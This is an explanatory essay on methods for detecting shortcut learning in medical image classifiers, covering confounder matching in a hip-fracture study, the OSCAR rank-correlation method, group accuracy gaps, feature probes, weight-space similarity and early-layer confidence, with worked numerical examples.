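In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) tested reliance more directly. They used 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, about 3% of which showed a fracture. Features from a standard image network identified the scanner model with an AUROC of 1.00, the manufacturer with 0.98, and fractures with 0.78.

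To find out what the fracture classifier was using, Badgeley and colleagues changed the test set instead of editing the images. For each X-ray with a fracture, they selected one without a fracture from a similar patient. A classifier that detects broken bones should still tell the two apart.

| How they selected the images without fractures | AUROC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Same age and sex | 0.76 |
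| Also similar body-mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also similar scanner, department and other hospital variables | 0.52 |

With full matching, the classifier did no better than chance (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). It had been detecting patient characteristics and circumstances associated with fractures rather than the fractures themselves. Hospital variables alone predicted fractures with an AUROC of 0.89.

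This evidence comes from hospital records, not attribution maps. A map might well have highlighted the hip, since the scanner affects the image there too. Unlike editing, matching doesn't require knowing what a scanner's signature looks like or how to remove it. But the hospital must have recorded the relevant variables, and matching on age and sex alone would have missed the problem.

The design of the classifier probably made the result more extreme. Badgeley and colleagues reduced each X-ray to ten numbers that captured the main ways the image features varied, and the scanner model was the best predictor of eight of them. They also had only 572 images with fractures to train on. Another research group's more elaborate network, which first cropped the X-ray to the hip joint and kept it at a higher resolution, had an AUROC of 0.99 on both random and matched test images. That comparison matched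 images on fewer variables, but it suggests that a fracture classifier need not rely on hospital variables.

The score of 1.00 for scanners measures how well the X-rays identify the scanner. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a toolkit for detecting shortcuts in a network's internal features, incorrectly cites the study as an example of scanner identity predicting hip fractures with perfect accuracy.

### Diet from knee X-rays

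Hill and colleagues (2024) showed how easily a network can appear to predict something absurd. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* describes how they trained one to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoid refried beans. Its predictions were moderately accurate and came with spurious saliency maps.

*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* presents this as an example of networks finding chance associations in large datasets. But chance associations should not normally hold in new patients. Another possible explanation is that diet varies with something the X-ray reveals, such as age, sex or the clinic that took it. In either case, a map can highlight part of the knee. Nobody would mistake that for medical evidence when the label is diet, but if the label had been a disease, a doctor might have found a plausible reason for the highlighted region.

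### How OSCAR compares three models

A single map may reveal little about a diffuse confounder, but small differences can add up over a whole dataset. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, developed OSCAR to look for such differences. It tests whether a model's maps resemble those of another model that predicts a suspected trait. In one experiment, the task was to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in CheXpert X-rays, and the suspected confounder was sex. The procedure has seven steps:

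1. Train three models. The audited model learned from 10,000 images in which nearly all patients with fluid were women and nearly all those without it were men, with only 25 exceptions in each class. A reference model learned the same task from 10,000 images divided equally between the four combinations of sex and diagnosis. A third model learned to predict sex from the balanced images.
2. Make an attribution map of every test image with each model. Achara and colleagues mainly used Grad-CAM.
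3. Divide every image into the same regions, average the attribution in each, and rank the regions from most to least important.
4. Take the median rank of each region over all test images. The resulting list of numbers is the model's rank profile.
5. Compute the partial correlation between the audited model and the sex model, taking the reference model into account.
6. Test whether the correlation could easily be due to chance.
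7. Map how much each region contributes to the correlation.

The partial correlation is necessary because most models of chest X-rays will rank the chest above the corners. The profiles of the audited model and the sex model could therefore be similar for reasons that have nothing to do with sex. OSCAR predicts both profiles from the reference profile by linear regression, then correlates the errors of these predictions, called residuals:

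ρ = Σᵣ aᵣsᵣ / √(Σᵣ aᵣ² × Σᵣ sᵣ²),

where aᵣ and sᵣ are the residuals of the audited model and the sex model for region r. A positive value means that the audited model tends to depart from the reference in the same regions, and in the same direction, as the sex model.

Here is an example with four regions, where rank 1 is the most important:

| Region | Reference rank | Audited rank | Sex-model rank | a | s | a × s |
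|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1.2 | −1.5 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0.2 |

The products add up to 4. The squared residuals add up to 3.2 and 5, so ρ = 4/√(3.2 × 5) = 1. The ordinary correlation between the audited model and the sex model is only 0.8.

The last column gives each region's contribution, apart from scaling. Regions 2 and 3 contribute equally, although both models rank region 2 higher than expected from the reference model and region 3 lower. A bright region on OSCAR's contribution map can therefore be one that both models rank lower than expected, so a reviewer should check the ranks as well.

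To test whether a correlation could be due to chance, the software shuffles the regions of the rank profiles 10,000 times and counts how often the shuffled correlation is at least as far from zero as the real one. This test may find significance too easily, because neighbouring regions have similar scores and shuffling destroys that similarity. The scores are similar because an image of 224 × 224 pixels has 196 regions of 16 × 16 pixels, but a ResNet50's last layer produces a Grad-CAM map with only 49 cells. Achara and colleagues also resampled the test images to get a confidence interval, and repeated the training from many random starting points to check that the correlations were stable.

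### OSCAR's results on faces, chest X-rays and brain scans

Achara and colleagues applied OSCAR to the detection of blond hair in CelebA portraits, pleural effusion in CheXpert X-rays and Alzheimer's disease in brain MRI scans. The suspected confounder in each task was gender or sex. For the brain scans, they used the regions of an anatomical atlas instead of square blocks. They also trained a probe to predict the trait from the internal features of the audited and reference models. The table gives the partial correlations and the probe's AUROC.

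| Images and network | Partial correlation | Probe on audited model | Probe on reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ResNet50 | 0.96 | 0.982 | 0.972 |
| CelebA, InceptionV3 | 0.85 | 0.944 | 0.942 |
| CheXpert, ResNet50 | 0.91 | 0.924 | 0.909 |
| CheXpert, InceptionV3 | 0.79 | 0.877 | 0.758 |
| Brain MRI, ResNet50 | 0.89 | 0.793 | 0.756 |

Changing the size or shape of the regions made little difference to the correlations. To test whether the correlations depended on the bias in the training data, Achara and colleagues raised the number of exceptions in each class of portraits and X-rays from 25 to 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000, or 40% of the training set. Worst-group accuracy rose and the partial correlation fell, towards zero for the ResNet50 on chest X-rays and below zero for portraits.

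Achara and colleagues suggest that the difference reflects how localised the confounder is. Gender cues in a face appear in specific places, such as the jaw, so a model that stops using them may shift to the hair. In a chest X-ray, the shadow of breast tissue can affect a large area. They acknowledge that this explanation is uncertain, partly because pleural effusion itself does not always appear in the same place.

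They also tried to reduce each model's reliance on the trait by giving less weight to the regions OSCAR identified. For the ResNet50 on portraits, worst-group accuracy rose from 20.8% to 74.8%, while maps with the regions moved around gave an average of only 21.1%, which is good evidence that the regions mattered. For a ResNet50 on chest X-rays, accuracy rose only from 25.9% to 30.3%, and for InceptionV3 it fell slightly. Giving regions less weight is a poor remedy if the confounder is everywhere, although the varying position of the fluid could also explain the small effect.

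The probe results show that encoding a trait is not evidence that a model relies on it. For the ResNet50 on chest X-rays, the probe recovered sex from the balanced model almost as well as from the biased one (AUROC 0.909 against 0.924), even though the balanced model had much higher worst-group accuracy. A reviewer who found an AUROC of 0.909 in a single model could not tell which of the two it resembled. For InceptionV3, however, balanced training lowered the AUROC on chest X-rays from 0.877 to 0.758. Biased training data can therefore make a model encode a trait more strongly, but not consistently enough for the probe to work as a test of reliance.

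### What OSCAR needs and what it can miss

OSCAR can test sex as a suspected confounder even if nobody knows how sex appears in an X-ray. But the sex model needs a sex label for every training image, so OSCAR can't discover a confounder that nobody has named. To test whether the scanner is a confounder, a reviewer would need to know which scanner took each image.

The reference model requires balanced data, which may not exist. CelebA had only 1,374 blond men for training, compared with 2,500 people in each of the other three groups. For the brain scans, there were too few patients to build a fully balanced set of the right size. The reference model may also rely partly on the trait, in which case the partial correlation would hide any reliance the two models share.

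The images must also line up, so that a region shows the same part of the subject in each one. Cropped faces and frontal chest X-rays line up approximately, and Achara and colleagues aligned the brain scans with an atlas. Photographs of birds in different poses would not be suitable.

Taking the median can hide a confounder that appears in only some images. If a tag makes the corner the most important region in 20% of images and the corner ranks about 150th in the rest, its median rank is still about 150. OSCAR would miss a tag like the one on the horse photographs. Achara and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier may rely on a confounder in only some subsets of the data, and they suggest combining OSCAR with methods for finding those subsets.

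Even a high correlation shows only that two models rank regions similarly; they may use different features within those regions. If scanner noise were uniform across the image, a model trained to recognise the scanner might not rely on any region more than the others. The published experiments tested sex and gender, so it is unclear how well OSCAR would work for scanner noise.

### Comparing accuracy between groups

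The simplest check without a map is worst-group accuracy, which requires a label for the suspected trait and enough test images in each group.

Grouping images by the trait alone can miss the problem. The tag-only model correctly classifies 95% of the tagged images and 95% of the untagged ones, so its failure on diseased patients without a tag appears only if we also group the images by diagnosis.

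Faint random noise can also cause a gap between groups. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) added such noise to training images so that it always accompanied one class. They then measured the gap in sensitivity, the share of positive cases that the model detects, between test images that followed this pairing and those that broke it. The gap was 1.00, the largest possible, for both chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions.

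However, models trained on clean images also had gaps of 0.13 for X-rays and 0.41 for skin lesions, although they could not have learned to treat the noise as a sign of disease. Boland and colleagues suspect that the noise hid useful texture. A gap shows that the model performs differently in two groups, but not that it has learned to use the difference between them as a shortcut. Matching, as in the hip-fracture study, can rule out some other explanations, but only those involving variables that someone has recorded.

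### Changing what the model encodes

Another approach is shortcut testing, which Brown and colleagues proposed in 2023. It changes how strongly a model encodes a trait and checks whether the model's errors change. According to Achara and colleagues, the tests showed that clinical models often encode traits such as age or sex, but that this does not always cause unfair predictions. The approach requires labels for the trait and access to the model's internal features or its training.

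Achara and colleagues tried a simpler test inspired by this work. They trained a linear probe to find the direction v in the model's features that best predicts sex or gender, then removed that direction:

h′ = h − (h·v)v,

where h is the list of features and v has length 1. If a model's features are (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), the new features are (0, 4). A model that relied on the first feature would now give a different answer.

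Removing the direction had a negligible effect, even on the biased models, which had very low worst-group accuracy. The test would therefore have wrongly suggested that they did not rely on the trait. Achara and colleagues infer that this reliance was not confined to a single linear direction. Removing one direction can leave the same information elsewhere in the features, just as covering one square leaves the scanner grain in the other eight.

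### Comparing the weights for two tasks

*Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) compares how a network's features are weighted in two tasks. A classifier's last layer multiplies the features by a list of weights w_d to get a diagnosis score. The method freezes the rest of the network and trains a new last layer, with weights w_m, to predict something else, such as the scanner. It projects both lists onto the main directions in which the features vary and computes their cosine similarity:

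cos = (w_d·w_m) / (|w_d| × |w_m|).

Weights of (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25 = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. The study treats a value far from zero as a sign that the two tasks use the same features. As a baseline, it also measures the similarity between unrelated tasks, which is usually close to zero.

In one experiment, a network identified the fetal body part shown in an ultrasound image. A probe could recover the scanner from the network's features with an AUROC of 0.914, but the weights for predicting the scanner and the body part had low similarity. The researchers then selected training images so that most images of each body part came from one scanner, including 700 of 1,000 femur images. The weights became more similar, especially in a network trained to predict both the body part and the scanner.

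They also examined an existing model that predicts premature birth from ultrasound images of the cervix. Its weights were moderately similar to those for cervical length, an established risk factor, and weakly similar to those for the scanner. They were strongly similar to those for birth weight, but the features predicted birth weight so poorly (AUROC 0.612) that the researchers consider this result meaningless.

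The study acknowledges that high similarity does not show which task depends on the other's features. In the biased dataset, the layer trained to predict the scanner could have learned to recognise the femur. Training that layer on balanced data would reduce the problem.

Low similarity does not rule out a shortcut, contrary to the study's claim. Suppose one feature is s + n and another is n, where s is 1 for the new scanner and 0 for the old one, and n is unrelated variation. Subtracting the second feature from the first identifies the scanner best, which gives weights of (1, −1). If the diagnosis score adds the two features, its weights are (1, 1) and the similarity is zero. But the score is s + 2n, so switching from the old scanner to the new one raises it by 1. Comparing average diagnosis scores between scanners for patients with the same diagnosis would expose this dependence. The study's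 method also assumes linear relationships and can miss shortcuts that combine several recorded variables.

### Confidence in the early layers

The first layers of an image network mainly detect simple patterns, such as edges and texture, so a network that relies on noise may be able to reach an answer unusually early. Boland and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-18 that detects a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. They attached a small classifier to several of its layers and measured the confidence of each one as

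C = Σ |f(x) − 0.5|,

where f(x) is the predicted probability of disease and the sum runs over the test images. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, while two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.

Boland and colleagues compared a network trained on clean images with networks trained on images with a planted confounder. When the confounder was noise, the network trained on it was far more confident than the clean one in its earliest layers. When the confounder was a small square, the large difference appeared only in later layers. They suggest that the network needs less processing to detect noise than to recognise a shape.

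This check doesn't need a label for the suspected trait on every image, and it could reveal a confounder that a map would not show. But early confidence is suspicious only if the task should be difficult, since a network could also use simple texture that is real evidence of disease. In these experiments, a network trained on clean data provided a baseline. A reviewer who doesn't know the confounder may have no such network, because selecting clean images requires knowing what to exclude. The planted confounders also matched the diagnosis perfectly in this comparison, so a more weakly correlated confounder might be much harder to detect.
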